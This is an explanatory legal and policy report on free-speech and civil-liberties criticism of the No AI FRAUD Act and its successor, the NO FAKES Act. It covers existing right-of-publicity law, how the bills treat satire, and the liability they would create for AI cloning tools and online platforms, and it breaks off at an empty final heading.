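# Free-speech and civil-liberties criticism of the No AI FRAUD Act

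## What the bill proposed and whether existing law left a gap

The No AI FRAUD Act (H.R. 6943) was a US House bill that would have given every person a federal property right in their own voice and likeness, enforceable in court against AI-made and other digital copies. Its full title is the No Artificial Intelligence Fake Replicas And Unauthorized Duplications Act. Rep. María Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced it on January 10, 2024. Rep. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, co-wrote it, and Reps. Nathaniel Moran, Joseph Morelle and Rob Wittman were also original sponsors. Musicians and their organizations backed the bill. Civil-liberties groups and legal scholars objected to its effect on speech, the lawsuits it would encourage against toolmakers and platforms, and the power it would give companies over performers' identities. They also questioned whether the country needed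 a new federal right at all.

The U.S. Congress' *No AI FRAUD Act* (2024) opens with findings that list the abuses its sponsors had in mind. In April 2023 someone used AI to make a song, "Heart on My Sleeve", that imitated the recording artists Drake and The Weeknd and reportedly drew more than 11 million views. That October an advertisement for a dental plan used the face of the actor Tom Hanks, who had not endorsed it. Later that month someone made fake nude images of high school girls in Westfield, New Jersey. The findings also cite a second fake song, with the voices of Justin Bieber, Daddy Yankee and Bad Bunny, and a Department of Homeland Security report that put the number of known fake nudes of women above 100,000 as of October 2020. Whether existing law left a gap depends a good deal on which of these abuses one considers, because the harms differ. A fake song competes with a musician's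 work and a fake endorsement trades on an actor's name, while a schoolgirl in a fake nude has no commercial interest at stake.

The bill would have created a single property right in a person's voice and likeness, which its owner could transfer and heirs could inherit. Without the right holder's consent, a person would have been liable for offering a "personalized cloning service", knowingly publishing a "digital voice replica" or "digital depiction", or knowingly helping someone else do either. A cloning service was a tool or device whose primary purpose or function is to make digital copies of particular, identified people. A voice replica was a recording made or altered with digital technology that imitates a person in something they did not perform. A depiction was a replica, imitation or approximation of a person's likeness made or altered, even in part, with digital technology. A successful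 plaintiff would have collected at least $50,000 per violation for a cloning service and at least $5,000 for a replica. If a defendant raised a First Amendment defense, the court would have balanced the public's interest in the use against the property interest.

### The right that states already recognize

When the bill was proposed, the right of publicity, found mainly in state law, already let people stop others from using their name, image or voice without permission. Jennifer Rothman, a University of Pennsylvania law professor who has written a history of the right, traces it in *Statement of Jennifer E. Rothman* (2024) to an earlier disruptive technology, the hand-held camera. In 1900 Abigail Roberson, who had sat for a private portrait, sued after finding her face on 25,000 advertisements for flour. New York's highest court ruled against her in 1902. The legislature responded the next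 year with a statute, still in force, that bars using a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. Georgia's courts reached a similar result in 1905 without a statute, in a case against an insurance company that had used a man's photograph in an advertisement.

The Congressional Research Service counts 25 states with right-of-publicity statutes. Some of them, including California, also protect the right through court decisions, and elsewhere it rests on court decisions alone. According to Rothman, every state that has considered whether to recognize the right has adopted some version of it.

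The state versions differ, though. Some laws protect only people who live in the state. The rules on what happens after death vary widely, and courts use at least five approaches to decide when the First Amendment defeats a claim. The most important difference for the No AI FRAUD Act was whether a claim requires a commercial use. Rothman notes in an earlier article that many states also allow claims over noncommercial speech, including news reports, political campaigns and video games. Goodyear (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, describes the opposite trend, in which a right that began as a protection of privacy and dignity is now "increasingly limited to commercial uses".

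The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, also allows a suit for false endorsement when someone misleads the public into thinking that a person sponsors or approves of a product. The singer Tom Waits won on this ground in 1992, after the snack maker Frito-Lay ran an advertisement performed by a singer who imitated his voice. State publicity claims do not require confusion, so an imitator cannot defeat one by adding a disclaimer.

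### The hearing in Los Angeles

On February 2, 2024, two days before the Grammy Awards, a House Judiciary subcommittee under Rep. Darrell Issa heard testimony on the bill at the Los Angeles Convention Center (transcript in House Judiciary Committee, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, 2024). The country singer Lainey Wilson spoke for the bill on behalf of the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creators' groups. She had seen Facebook advertisements in which a copy of her sold weight-loss gummies, and even people in her crew believed them. Harvey Mason Jr., head of the Recording Academy, which awards the Grammys, also endorsed the bill. Rothman was the critic on the panel. The fourth witness, Christopher Mohr of the Software and Information Industry Association, had no position on the bill but wanted Congress to tie any new statute to a specific harm.

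Outside the hearing, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, had come out against the bill in January. Ten days after the hearing, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also argued against the bill in a post titled *Protecting Taylor Swift from Deepfake Nudes Doesn't Require a New Civil Right* (2024). Sexually explicit AI images of the singer had spread online in late January, and Dean told the hearing that one image had drawn 47 million views before it was removed. The foundation accused some politicians of using the outrage to win support for an expansive federal right of publicity.

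### Did the cited cases fall outside existing law?

Salazar had said that the bill "plugs a hole in the law". Rothman testified that the incidents raised in Congress already violated state publicity law, and that several also violated federal law. She argued that existing law covered enough misuses of AI that the bar for new legislation should be high, though she did not claim it covered all of them. She also thought courts should first have a chance to work through real disputes.

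Hanks is the easiest of her examples for existing law to address, because publicity statutes and the Lanham Act were written to cover unauthorized celebrity endorsements. Mohr agreed that federal law already provides a remedy. In April 2024 testimony at a Senate hearing on a different bill, the NO FAKES Act, Ramsey (2024) likewise wrote that the two bodies of law "can often provide a remedy" in disputes over digital replicas.

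The fake Drake song is a less clear case. Rep. Hank Johnson asked Mason whether the artists could have had the song taken down if it had not sampled an earlier Drake recording. Mason said no, because the takedown had rested on the sample and copyright does not protect a voice as such. Rothman answered that Drake and The Weeknd would still have had claims for false endorsement, trademark infringement and violation of their publicity rights. Both can be right, because they were talking about different remedies. A copyright notice can get a song removed without a lawsuit, whereas a publicity claim may produce damages long after the song has spread. Nothing happened when Rothman reported someone impersonating her online, but when she complained that the impersonator had used her copyrighted photograph, it came down at once. How far platforms may ignore complaints about impersonation depends on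 Section 230, the law that shields online services from most liability for what users post.

Her list of precedents also includes a loss. Performers recorded for the arcade game *Mortal Kombat* sued when the makers reused their performances in home versions, and in 1997 a federal court in Illinois held that copyright law overrode their publicity claims. The band No Doubt did better against the makers of the game *Band Hero*, who had gone beyond what the band had agreed to. State law therefore looks strongest against a stranger who clones a voice and weaker against a company that owns the original recording.

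The case of the New Jersey girls is the hardest to reconcile with the view that existing law was enough. Rothman wrote that circulating such images "should violate" state publicity and privacy laws, which is softer than her language about Hanks. She also conceded that a teenager with no commercial identity may struggle to show a financial loss, and that a lawyer has little reason to take the case. She recommended statutory damages, which are set by law for each violation and require no proof of actual loss, and the No AI FRAUD Act included them. Mohr, who thought current law adequate for much else, said that Congress "can and should act" on sexually explicit deepfakes because it was ambiguous at best whether the existing federal statute on revenge porn covered them. That argument supports a narrow law, and Congress later passed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025. The act makes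 it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request, but it doesn't give victims a right to sue.

Moran also argued at the hearing that even if the claims exist, they vary so much that an artist may have to pursue them "State by State by State". Rothman disagreed, saying that a singer who wins in California collects damages there and doesn't need to sue again in other states. The only serious jurisdictional problem she could identify was that Drake is Canadian and some states protect only their own residents, but he would still have federal claims. Moran also quoted her statement that the case law offers no "stable or predictable roadmap", but she had written that about conflicts between publicity law and copyright. She did agree that Congress had an opportunity to harmonize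 state laws.

The No AI FRAUD Act would not have made the law uniform across states. Its "No Preemption" clause preserved every right under other laws, so the differing state laws would have remained in force alongside a new federal right. Rothman had warned in her statement that a federal law of this type could make matters worse by adding another conflicting set of rules. The bill would still have given people in every state the same minimum protection, which would have helped those whose own states offer little.

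### Dean's questions and the Copyright Office's answer

Rothman had said that Taylor Swift would have a straightforward publicity suit. After the hearing, Dean (2024) challenged this in *Questions for the Record from Rep. Dean for Ms. Jennifer Rothman*, asking whether many states limit such claims to commercial purposes and whether posting fake nudes online would count as commercial. In a state with that limit, it probably would not, unless the person posting them was selling something. Goodyear, interviewed for Tech Policy Press' *Swift Justice*, read Tennessee law as giving Swift a right in her name, photograph and likeness, but only against commercial uses. False-endorsement law is little help either, since people are unlikely to mistake a fake nude for an endorsement.

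Dean's second question was what Swift could do in Tennessee and Rhode Island about videos on X that used a clone of her voice to make her appear to say political phrases. Rothman's statement had named both among the states that would give Swift a claim, but Dean understood that neither state's publicity law covered a voice. Dean was correct about Tennessee's statute. JD Supra's *ROP on the Rise* describes the state's 1984 act as covering name, photograph and likeness until the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security) added voice in 2024. Tennessee's legislators evidently saw a gap, but because they filled it themselves within months of the hearing, the change supports leaving the matter to the states about as much as it supports Dean's case.

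Issa also asked Rothman, in *Questions for the Record from Rep. Issa for Ms. Jennifer Rothman* (2024), whether recent technology had exposed legal gaps and whether current laws were "adequate for now". Rothman replied in writing to both members. Her account of the exchange, *House Subcommittee Sends Follow-Up Questions After AI Hearing* (March 12, 2024), describes the voice problem as "the absence of explicit inclusion of voice protection in a few states". In her February statement, she says the right of publicity extends to voice and to virtually any other sign of identity, so a singer may still be protected where a statute doesn't mention voice. But a singer who must first persuade a court of this is in a weaker position than one who can point to a statute.

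In July 2024 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, concluded in a report on digital replicas that existing law was inadequate and that Congress should pass a new federal statute. Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents writers, noted in its summary the growing number of differing state laws, which the report treated as strengthening the case for a single federal rule. The Office's finding lends weight to Salazar's claim that existing law left a gap, but it did not endorse her bill's approach. The Office opposed letting people sell the right outright, which H.R. 6943 would have allowed.

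### From H.R. 6943 to the NO FAKES Act

By then the House bill had stalled in the Judiciary Committee, where it was sent on the day of its introduction, and it died in January 2025 when that Congress ended. The NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) took its place, although senators had circulated a draft of that bill in October 2023, before the House bill was introduced. People easily confuse the two names. At the Los Angeles hearing, Dean introduced herself as a co-author of "the No AI FAKES".

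Senators formally introduced the NO FAKES Act at the end of July 2024, and Salazar and Dean introduced a House version that September. Sponsors in both chambers reintroduced it in April 2025, and *From Merchandise to Movies* (Sheffner, 2026) cites that Senate bill as S. 1367. The current version dates from May 20, 2026. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) names Salazar and Dean as the House members who introduced it alongside four senators. The two representatives had also written its predecessor, the No AI FRAUD Act. The revision adds a procedure for contesting takedowns and an exemption for libraries, archives and research institutions. It would also override future state laws on digital replicas while sparing at least some existing ones, which would make the law more uniform across states than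 H.R. 6943 would have.

EFF also opposes the NO FAKES Act. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, wrote for the group that it would add a layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of AI replicas. Nine days later, on June 18, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the Senate version, S. 4591, by voice vote. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* reported concerns, mostly about free speech, from Democrat Alex Padilla and Republicans Ted Cruz, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt. It also quoted Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology trade group, as saying that the bill "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised".

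On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor, but Cruz single-handedly blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Blackburn had another possible way to pass it, having negotiated with the White House over a larger AI package that would include the NO FAKES Act. By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Unless both chambers pass S. 4591 before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, as H.R. 6943 did two years earlier.

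## Whether parody, satire, news and commentary were protected

The No AI FRAUD Act did not exempt parody, satire, news reporting or documentaries by name. A person who used someone's voice or likeness without consent would have had to show that the use fell outside the bill's definitions, that it caused only negligible harm, or that the First Amendment protected it.

Critics thought this put a great deal of ordinary speech at risk. A week after Salazar introduced the bill, Brown (2024) argued in *AI Fraud Act Could Outlaw Parodies, Political Cartoons, and More*, in the libertarian magazine Reason, that it could cover a *Saturday Night Live* sketch about Donald Trump. On February 1, the day before the Los Angeles hearing, seven organizations wrote to the subcommittee's leaders about both H.R. 6943 and the Senate's draft of the NO FAKES Act. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024)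 published the letter, and the other signers were the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), Fight for the Future, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom.

To test these warnings, suppose a comedian makes a video in which a senator's cloned voice boasts about doing favors for donors, labels it an AI-made fake and posts it online.

### What counted as a replica

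The bill covered the comedian's clone of the senator's voice. Its definition of "voice" included a simulation if people could readily identify the person, either from the sound or from other information displayed with it. The comedian's label names the senator, so even a poor imitation would qualify. The recording is also a digital voice replica, because the senator never gave this speech. The bill applied whether or not anyone would believe the recording was real.

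The definition of a digital depiction was even looser. EFF argued in January 2024 that it covered nearly any portrayal of a person, from "pictures of your kid" to docudramas and political cartoons. The text supports that reading, because a likeness could be an "actual or simulated image" and digital technology included ordinary computer software, so a photograph taken on a phone fits the definition.

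Only the definition of a voice replica excluded things the person had really done. An unedited video of the senator speaking on the Senate floor would not contain a voice replica, but its images could count as a depiction. The coalition letter described both bills as covering recordings in which a person did not actually perform, which made the House bill look narrower than it was.

A court could well have read the definition more narrowly. The heading of the operative clause is "Unauthorized Simulation of Voice or Likeness", and the findings are about fakes and altered media, which suggests that the sponsors weren't thinking of family photographs. But a photographer would have had to make that argument as a defendant. Brown's other example, in which someone films an impression of President Joe Biden on a phone and posts it, fits the definitions more easily because they expressly covered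 imitations.

### Knowledge, labels and damages

A publisher was liable only for acting "with knowledge" that the right holder had not authorized the replica. The coalition letter did not account for this when it warned that both bills would impose strict liability, meaning liability regardless of knowledge or intent, on anyone who created or shared a replica. In H.R. 6943, only the clause on offering cloning services imposed strict liability, because it had no knowledge requirement. The bill also did not penalize making a replica and keeping it private.

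The knowledge requirement would have protected a viewer who forwarded the video believing that the senator had approved it. It would not have protected the comedian, who knew that the senator had never agreed and whose label proved that knowledge. Satirists seldom ask their targets for permission, so nearly all of them would have had the knowledge required for liability. So would a news program that replayed the video to debunk it. The letter was wrong about the legal standard, but the practical concern it raised is valid for most people who make or report on satire.

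The bill also ruled out any defense based on a disclaimer that the replica was unauthorized or that the person imitated had no part in it. The Senate's NO FAKES draft had a similar rule. Ramsey (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, thought the rule sensible for sexually explicit fakes, since a label does not make them less humiliating. She was less sure that it belonged in a law against deceptive impersonation, because a disclaimer may clear up the confusion that such a law aims to prevent.

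If the comedian lost, the minimum award would have been $5,000 per violation. The $50,000 figure applied to cloning services, so the coalition letter was wrong to warn that a meme of an actor or politician could bring penalties of up to that amount. "Up to" was also wrong, because both amounts were minimums. A plaintiff who proved larger losses could have collected those instead, plus the comedian's profits from the video, and the court could have added punitive damages and the plaintiff's legal fees. The bill did not define a violation, so the comedian could not have known whether posting the same video on three sites would count as one violation or three.

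### The exemption for negligible harm

The comedian might have escaped liability under subsection (e), which exempted violations that caused only negligible harm. Harm included financial or physical injury, a raised risk of either, severe emotional distress, and a likelihood of deceiving the public or a court. The label would not have excused the violation, but the comedian could have offered it as evidence that the video was unlikely to deceive anyone.

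The court would then have weighed any harm against three considerations: whether the senator was necessary for and relevant to the video's primary expressive purpose, whether the use was "transformative", and whether it was constitutionally protected commentary on a matter of public concern. All three favor a labeled video about a senator's conduct in office.

Even so, the comedian could not have relied on the exemption. Rothman (2024), in *House's Draft AI Bill Risks Loss of Control over Our Own Voices*, found it unclear what harm, "if anything", would count as negligible. Effective satire is supposed to hurt its target, and the bill's list of harms was open-ended. Brown objected that counting emotional distress made the test subjective, though her article left out that the distress had to be severe. Rothman also pointed out that the bill did not define "transformative", a term courts borrowed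 from copyright law and the Supreme Court probably narrowed in a 2023 case about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. To decide whether a video was constitutionally protected commentary, a court would first have to do the First Amendment analysis that the exemption might have let it avoid.

The bill treated sexually explicit and intimate images as harmful in themselves, so they received no such weighing. This category included the fake nudes that prompted much of the support for the bill. Brown noted that it could also include erotic art and crude political images of Trump and Vladimir Putin in bed together. People who made such art and images would have had to rely on the First Amendment alone.

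### The First Amendment defense

Subsection (d) required courts to balance a First Amendment defense against the property interest. In doing so, they could consider whether the use was commercial, whether the person was necessary for and relevant to the work's primary expressive purpose, and whether the use competed with the right holder's work or otherwise reduced its value.

The comedian has a good case on these factors. The video is about the senator, so it needs the senator, and it does not compete with anything the senator sells. Advertising revenue from the video might count against the comedian, since the bill did not define "commercial". The case would be less certain if the comedian had used the senator's voice to complain about airline food. The joke might depend on the contrast between the speaker and the subject, but a judge could easily conclude that another voice would have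 worked.

Rothman objected mainly to this second factor. She wrote that the First Amendment does not require anyone to show that using a person's voice or likeness is "necessary", and she asked how courts would identify the primary expressive purpose of a historical novel, a docudrama or a work of fiction that mentions real people. EFF argued that the factors replaced the more rigorous analysis the Constitution requires with a "cramped version" of fair use, the copyright doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

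Both objections overstate how binding the factors were. EFF wrote that the balancing test "must consider" them, but under the bill a court "may" do so, and necessity was one of several considerations. Courts would still have had to do the balancing, starting from the premise that a property interest can outweigh protected speech.

The sponsors' best textual answer to critics was subsection (i), under which nothing in the act would "alter the application by a court of First Amendment protections" when a defendant raised them. Congress cannot reduce those protections by statute, so the clause mostly restated existing law. It was also hard to reconcile with the balancing instruction in subsection (d), which had no clear purpose if courts were to apply the First Amendment exactly as before. If the instruction did have some effect, subsection (i) was inaccurate. A judge would probably have resolved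 the conflict in favor of the Constitution, but a comedian deciding whether to post a video would have had no ruling to rely on.

### Why a successful defense can still chill speech

Critics of the bill predicted a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they fear a lawsuit. They did not generally predict that satirists would lose in court. Brown observed that even defendants who would win on First Amendment grounds have to spend time and money on the case, and that many would take the work down or never make it.

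The cost of a defense depends largely on when a judge can rule on it. A defendant can first ask the court to dismiss the case based on the complaint. If the judge refuses, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses, and the defendant can then ask for judgment without a trial. The comedian would want to win at the first stage by arguing that the video is obviously political satire and that no further evidence could change this. The bill made that harder. Whether the video harmed the senator and whether it reduced the value of someone's work are partly questions of fact, which judges often leave until both sides have gathered evidence.

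Ramsey recommended specific exemptions because they make it easier for judges to dismiss weak claims early and for platforms to recognize frivolous complaints. She called the House bill's defense vague because nobody could predict which uses it allowed until a court ruled. She expected some defendants to settle because they could not afford to wait for a ruling.

Cases under existing law support this concern. Sheffner (2024), in *Testimony of Benjamin S. Sheffner*, written for the Motion Picture Association, cites a convicted murderer's suit over a television docudrama. New York's courts eventually held that the First Amendment barred the claim, but the litigation took eight years and included an order, later overturned, that forbade the broadcast. The actress Olivia de Havilland also lost a suit over her portrayal in a docudrama, but only after a trial judge had let it proceed. Studios and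 broadcasters can afford to defend such suits. Under H.R. 6943, a comedian who won would probably still have had to pay for the defense, since Rothman read the bill's legal-fee provision as benefiting only injured plaintiffs.

The coalition letter's more fundamental complaint was that the bill put the burden of proof on the wrong party. It cited two Supreme Court decisions under which the government must prove that speech is unprotected. One concerned a state film censor and the other a state limit on the fees of professional fundraisers. In both cases the state was restricting speech, and the letter did not explain why the rule should also apply to a lawsuit between private parties. The point about cost does not depend on this argument.

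### The sponsors' reply and the test of strict scrutiny

Dean said the bill was not meant to chill parody and satire. In a press release that Brown quotes, Salazar and Dean described it as balancing control over one's identity with "First Amendment protections to safeguard speech and innovation". There is no reason to doubt their intentions, but a plaintiff's lawyer would have relied on the bill's text, which did not contain the words "parody" or "satire".

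Lainey Wilson and Harvey Mason Jr. made a different argument, based on artists' own expression. Singers communicate through their voices, and a convincing clone can attribute to an artist a song or an opinion that the artist would never have chosen. This argument is strongest for deceptive fakes such as "Heart on My Sleeve" and weakest for the comedian's video, which is labeled to show that the senator is not speaking. The argument may give Congress a reason to legislate, but it does not settle the constitutional question, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private individuals.

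Whether the reason is good enough depends on how strictly courts would review the law. Sheffner addressed the NO FAKES draft, but in a footnote he criticized the House bill's "extremely broad scope" and said that the MPA shared many of Rothman's, Reason's and EFF's concerns. His argument, which applies to both bills, is that a ban on unauthorized replicas restricts speech based on its content, namely whom it depicts. Under the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, such laws are presumptively unconstitutional and survive only strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A federal appeals court had already applied this standard to California's right of publicity, in a soldier's suit over the film *The Hurt Locker*.

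Sheffner accepted that protecting performers' livelihoods might be a compelling interest, but he saw no such interest in restricting creative depictions of public figures. In *Forrest Gump* (1994), for example, the hero talks with Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon, and the series *For All Mankind* shows a John Lennon who was never murdered criticizing President Reagan. The MPA therefore wanted the right to cover only replicas that replace a living professional's performance and are likely to deceive the public. It would not cover the comedian's video, which neither replaces such a performance nor is likely to deceive the public.

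Ramsey, an academic, reached a similar conclusion to the MPA, whose members make films about real people and have a stake in the outcome. She expected courts to apply strict scrutiny to noncommercial speech, including films and political speech, and a more lenient test to advertising that does not mislead. She advised Congress to write separate provisions for deceptive impersonation, sexually explicit fakes and the replacement of performers, each with its own defenses. She thought the NO FAKES draft failed constitutional scrutiny because it used one broad claim for all these harms. H.R. 6943 also relied on one broad claim, and had fewer exceptions.

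Calling the right "intellectual property" would probably not have changed the First Amendment analysis. Brown suspected that the sponsors used the term to move depictions of people into a category that the First Amendment protects less. The Supreme Court has declined to apply heightened scrutiny to some copyright laws, but Ramsey considered those cases special because copyright protects neither facts nor ideas, has a broad fair-use defense, and rests on a specific clause of the Constitution. The law on publicity rights is not fully settled. Sheffner counted only one Supreme Court case on state regulation of a person's name, image or likeness, a 1977 decision that allowed a human cannonball to sue a television station for broadcasting his entire act.

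### Named exemptions in the NO FAKES Act

The Senate draft of October 2023 had dealt with several of these problems differently. It defined a digital replica as a new, computer-generated representation, and a phrase still in brackets would have required it to be "nearly indistinguishable" from the real person. The MPA urged the senators to keep the phrase, since it would exclude cartoon celebrities in *The Simpsons* and *South Park*, which an "approximation" under the House bill could include. The draft also exempted:

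- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts or reports
- documentaries, docudramas and historical or biographical works that depict people as themselves
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- advertisements for any of these uses
- minimal or incidental uses

Under this draft, the comedian could have pointed to the word "satire" in a first motion to dismiss, and the news program could have relied on the exemption for reporting. Ramsey judged the draft's list of exemptions better than anything in the House bill, though she wanted it to include teaching and a general fair-use defense for cases Congress had not foreseen.

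In the coalition letter they both signed, EFF and FIRE called the draft's exemptions "important and necessary" but doubted that these would prevent expensive lawsuits. A plaintiff can still dispute whether a video is satire, and a court must then decide. EFF has kept opposing the later versions. The May 2026 bill is the fourth, according to *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. On June 17, 2026, the day before the Senate Judiciary Committee approved that bill, Mullin (2026) wrote in EFF's *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News* that it would make lawful commentary and satire easier to suppress. EFF is concerned partly that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid liability.

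The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects to the terms "bona fide" and "consistent with the public interest" in the satire exemption, which it describes as limits that the First Amendment does not contain. A politician who dislikes a video could argue that its maker acted in bad faith or that the video serves no public interest.

Some limit on a satire defense is easy to justify. Ramsey thought the defense should not protect a replica that misleads reasonable people about who is speaking, and the MPA proposed a similar restriction for biographical films. But both limits depend on deception, which a court can assess by asking what viewers would believe. A test of good faith or public interest gives a judge more room to consider whether the satire was fair. Politicians readily disagreed about this in the committee's debate. According to the Cato Institute, Senator Peter Welch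 of Vermont argued that the bill was needed to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, also of Vermont, because the advertisement "was not satire". Balint's lawyers could make the same argument in court, and the advertisement's makers would have to defend the advertisement there.

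## Liability for AI tools and online platforms

The comedian in the earlier example needed software to clone the senator's voice and a website to host the video. H.R. 6943 could have let the senator sue the companies behind both. If the software counted as a personalized cloning service, its maker would have faced the $50,000 minimum even if it didn't know that the senator hadn't consented. The website's operator would have faced the $5,000 minimum only if it did know. The bill also applied to anyone who knowingly "materially contributes to, directs, or otherwise facilitates" either kind of conduct.

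The bill set no separate amount for facilitating a violation. A court would presumably have held facilitators liable for the same amount as the conduct they assisted, so a payment company that knowingly processed subscriptions to an unauthorized cloning app might have owed $50,000 per violation. An app store could have been in a worse position because it makes the app available to the public itself, so a plaintiff could have sued it as a distributor without proving knowledge.

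### Would an iPhone be a cloning service?

In January 2024 EFF said the bill's definition of a "cloning service" covered the iPhone. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the same claim in its mock award, *Worst for Innovation*. The App Association, which represents small software developers, thought the definition could include most smartphones and tablets.

The bill's definition was narrower than these critics suggested. It covered a tool or device "the primary purpose or function of which" is to produce replicas or depictions "of particular, identified individuals". EFF's paraphrase changed "the primary purpose" to "a primary purpose" and left out "identified". Chamber of Progress dropped the phrase about particular individuals. An iPhone takes pictures of people, but it also handles calls, messages, maps and payments, and Apple does not build it to copy particular people.

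In an essay for George Washington University's Deepfakes & Democracy Initiative, George Valases considered whether the phrase "particular, identified individuals" might limit the definition to tools made for a few named people, such as a program that produces only images of Taylor Swift. Valases rejected that reading because the bill gave every individual a property right, so excluding people copied by a more general tool would make little sense. Valases thought the phrase more likely covered any technology that depicts real, identifiable people. Under that reading, a camera maker might have needed permission from everyone its customers could photograph.

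This argument is weak. A person copied by a general tool would still have had a claim against whoever knowingly published the result. The bill's definition of a likeness also already required it to be readily identifiable as a real individual, so on Valases's reading the words "particular, identified" would have added almost nothing. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make words redundant, and would have had even more reason to avoid one that outlawed cameras. Valases conceded that courts were unlikely to go that far, but asked why Congress should leave the possibility open.

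Voice-cloning software that works on any uploaded recording is a more realistic test than a phone. Its main function is to copy particular people, but the user picks them, and the bill did not specify who had to identify the person or when. The definition therefore has at least three possible readings:

| Tool | Only people the maker selected | Also people the user selects | Any real people |
|---|---|---|---|
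| App offering 20 named singers' voices | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software that clones any uploaded voice | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| App that turns any uploaded photo into a fake nude | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Camera, phone or general image generator | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if depicting people is its primary function |

The first reading protects ordinary technology but leaves out the fake-nude apps that the sponsors surely wanted to reach. The second covers those apps, but also software with legitimate uses. Suppose a company preserves the voices of patients who are losing their speech. If one customer uploaded a neighbor's voice instead, the company could have owed $50,000 even if it didn't know about the upload. A knowledge requirement would have solved much of this problem.

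Valases proposed excluding any tool that "merely assists a human decision maker". This exclusion would have protected cameras and Photoshop, but not the company in this example, whose software does nearly all the work. At the Los Angeles hearing, Mohr compared generative AI to the Betamax video recorder, because both have many lawful uses, and doubted that a toolmaker would be liable for what users produced. But Mohr was talking about copyright. Under H.R. 6943, lawful uses would not have protected a tool whose primary function was cloning.

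### How the "intellectual property" label exposed platforms

If the comedian posted the video on YouTube and the senator sued YouTube, the company could normally ask the judge to dismiss the case at the start under Section 230, which prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of something a user posted. But Section 230 has an exception for laws "pertaining to intellectual property". H.R. 6943 classified the new right as intellectual property, and subsection (j) placed the act within that exception. YouTube would therefore have lost its immunity and had to argue that it lacked knowledge, that the harm was negligible or that the First Amendment protected the video.

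Rothman told the House Judiciary Committee that federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230's intellectual property exception covers state right-of-publicity claims. Platforms can therefore use Section 230 against such claims only in some parts of the country. H.R. 6943 would have removed Section 230 immunity nationwide for claims under the new federal right.

EFF predicted that plaintiffs would have "free rein to sue anyone that hosts or transmits AI-generated content". To win, though, they would have had to prove that the platform knew the replica was unauthorized. The bill did not define what would count as knowledge. If the senator's office emailed YouTube to complain, YouTube would know that the senator objected but might not know whether the recording was fake or whether someone else held the rights. A cautious company would assume that the email was enough to count as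 knowledge.

Because of this uncertainty, critics expected platforms to delete lawful posts. Keeping the comedian's video would earn YouTube a little advertising revenue, but if the video turned out to be unlawful, keeping it would cost at least $5,000 and probably legal fees. EFF expected services to filter uploads aggressively or stop accepting them, since many could not tell whether a clip involved AI and could not afford to fight improper claims. Valases likewise expected platforms to remove borderline material. The knowledge requirement might, however, have discouraged platforms from checking posts that nobody had complained about, because finding a fake could give them the knowledge that made them liable.

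Copyright law reduces this risk with a notice-and-takedown procedure. A platform that promptly removes material after a valid complaint can avoid damages, and the user can contest the removal. H.R. 6943 had no such procedure. A platform that deleted a clip within an hour of a complaint would have had a good argument that it never knowingly published the clip, but no guarantee of avoiding liability. The bill gave the user no right to an explanation or an appeal and set no penalty for a false complaint.

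### How much a company could have owed

The bill did not define "violation", so a company's minimum damages depended on what a court counted as one. For example, an app might offer the voices of 20 singers without their consent and be downloaded 10,000 times. At $50,000 per violation, the company would owe at least $1 million if each voice counted as a violation, or $500 million if each download did. Valases assumed that each sale would count, warning that a device maker could owe $50,000 "each time one is sold".

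At $5,000 per violation, a platform that knowingly hosts 200 unauthorized clips would owe $1 million if each clip counts as one violation. But the bill also applied to anyone who "transmits" a replica. If each clip had 1,000 views and a court counted every view as a transmission, the total would be $1 billion.

Judges would probably have been reluctant to award the largest damages. Even so, a startup could not have estimated its potential liability to within a factor of 500, and investors and insurers would have had trouble pricing that risk.

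### The case for holding hosts liable

At the hearing, Rep. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, argued that platforms earn revenue from deepfakes of prominent people while avoiding responsibility for the harm. Mason called liability a complicated question but thought it should extend to those who misuse the technology and those who distribute or host the results. When Gaetz asked whether platforms should be liable for spreading deepfakes, Mohr replied that current law was adequate for now.

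Gaetz overstated when he said that platforms currently had no such liability. Rothman had just testified that Section 230 does not block federal trademark and false-endorsement claims, though suing a host may still be harder than suing the advertiser. Gaetz's argument about incentives was stronger, because a platform that can usually get a lawsuit dismissed has less reason to spend money on answering complaints.

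Wilson said that whenever her team got one of the fake gummy advertisements removed from Facebook, another appeared, until she gave up. Mason compared the process to "Whack-a-Mole" and said it was hardest on independent artists, who have no label staff to file complaints. He added that even some large labels struggle to keep up with copyright violations.

Rothman agreed with much of this. She said that platforms "probably could do more than they currently are" and that they had used Section 230 to defeat claims that would otherwise have succeeded. But she expected the same problem to continue under any new law. H.R. 6943 would have given Wilson little help against repeat uploads, because it did not require a platform to look for further copies. If a different account uploaded the same advertisement the next day, Wilson would have had to show that Facebook knew about that upload too.

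### Tools and damages in the NO FAKES Act

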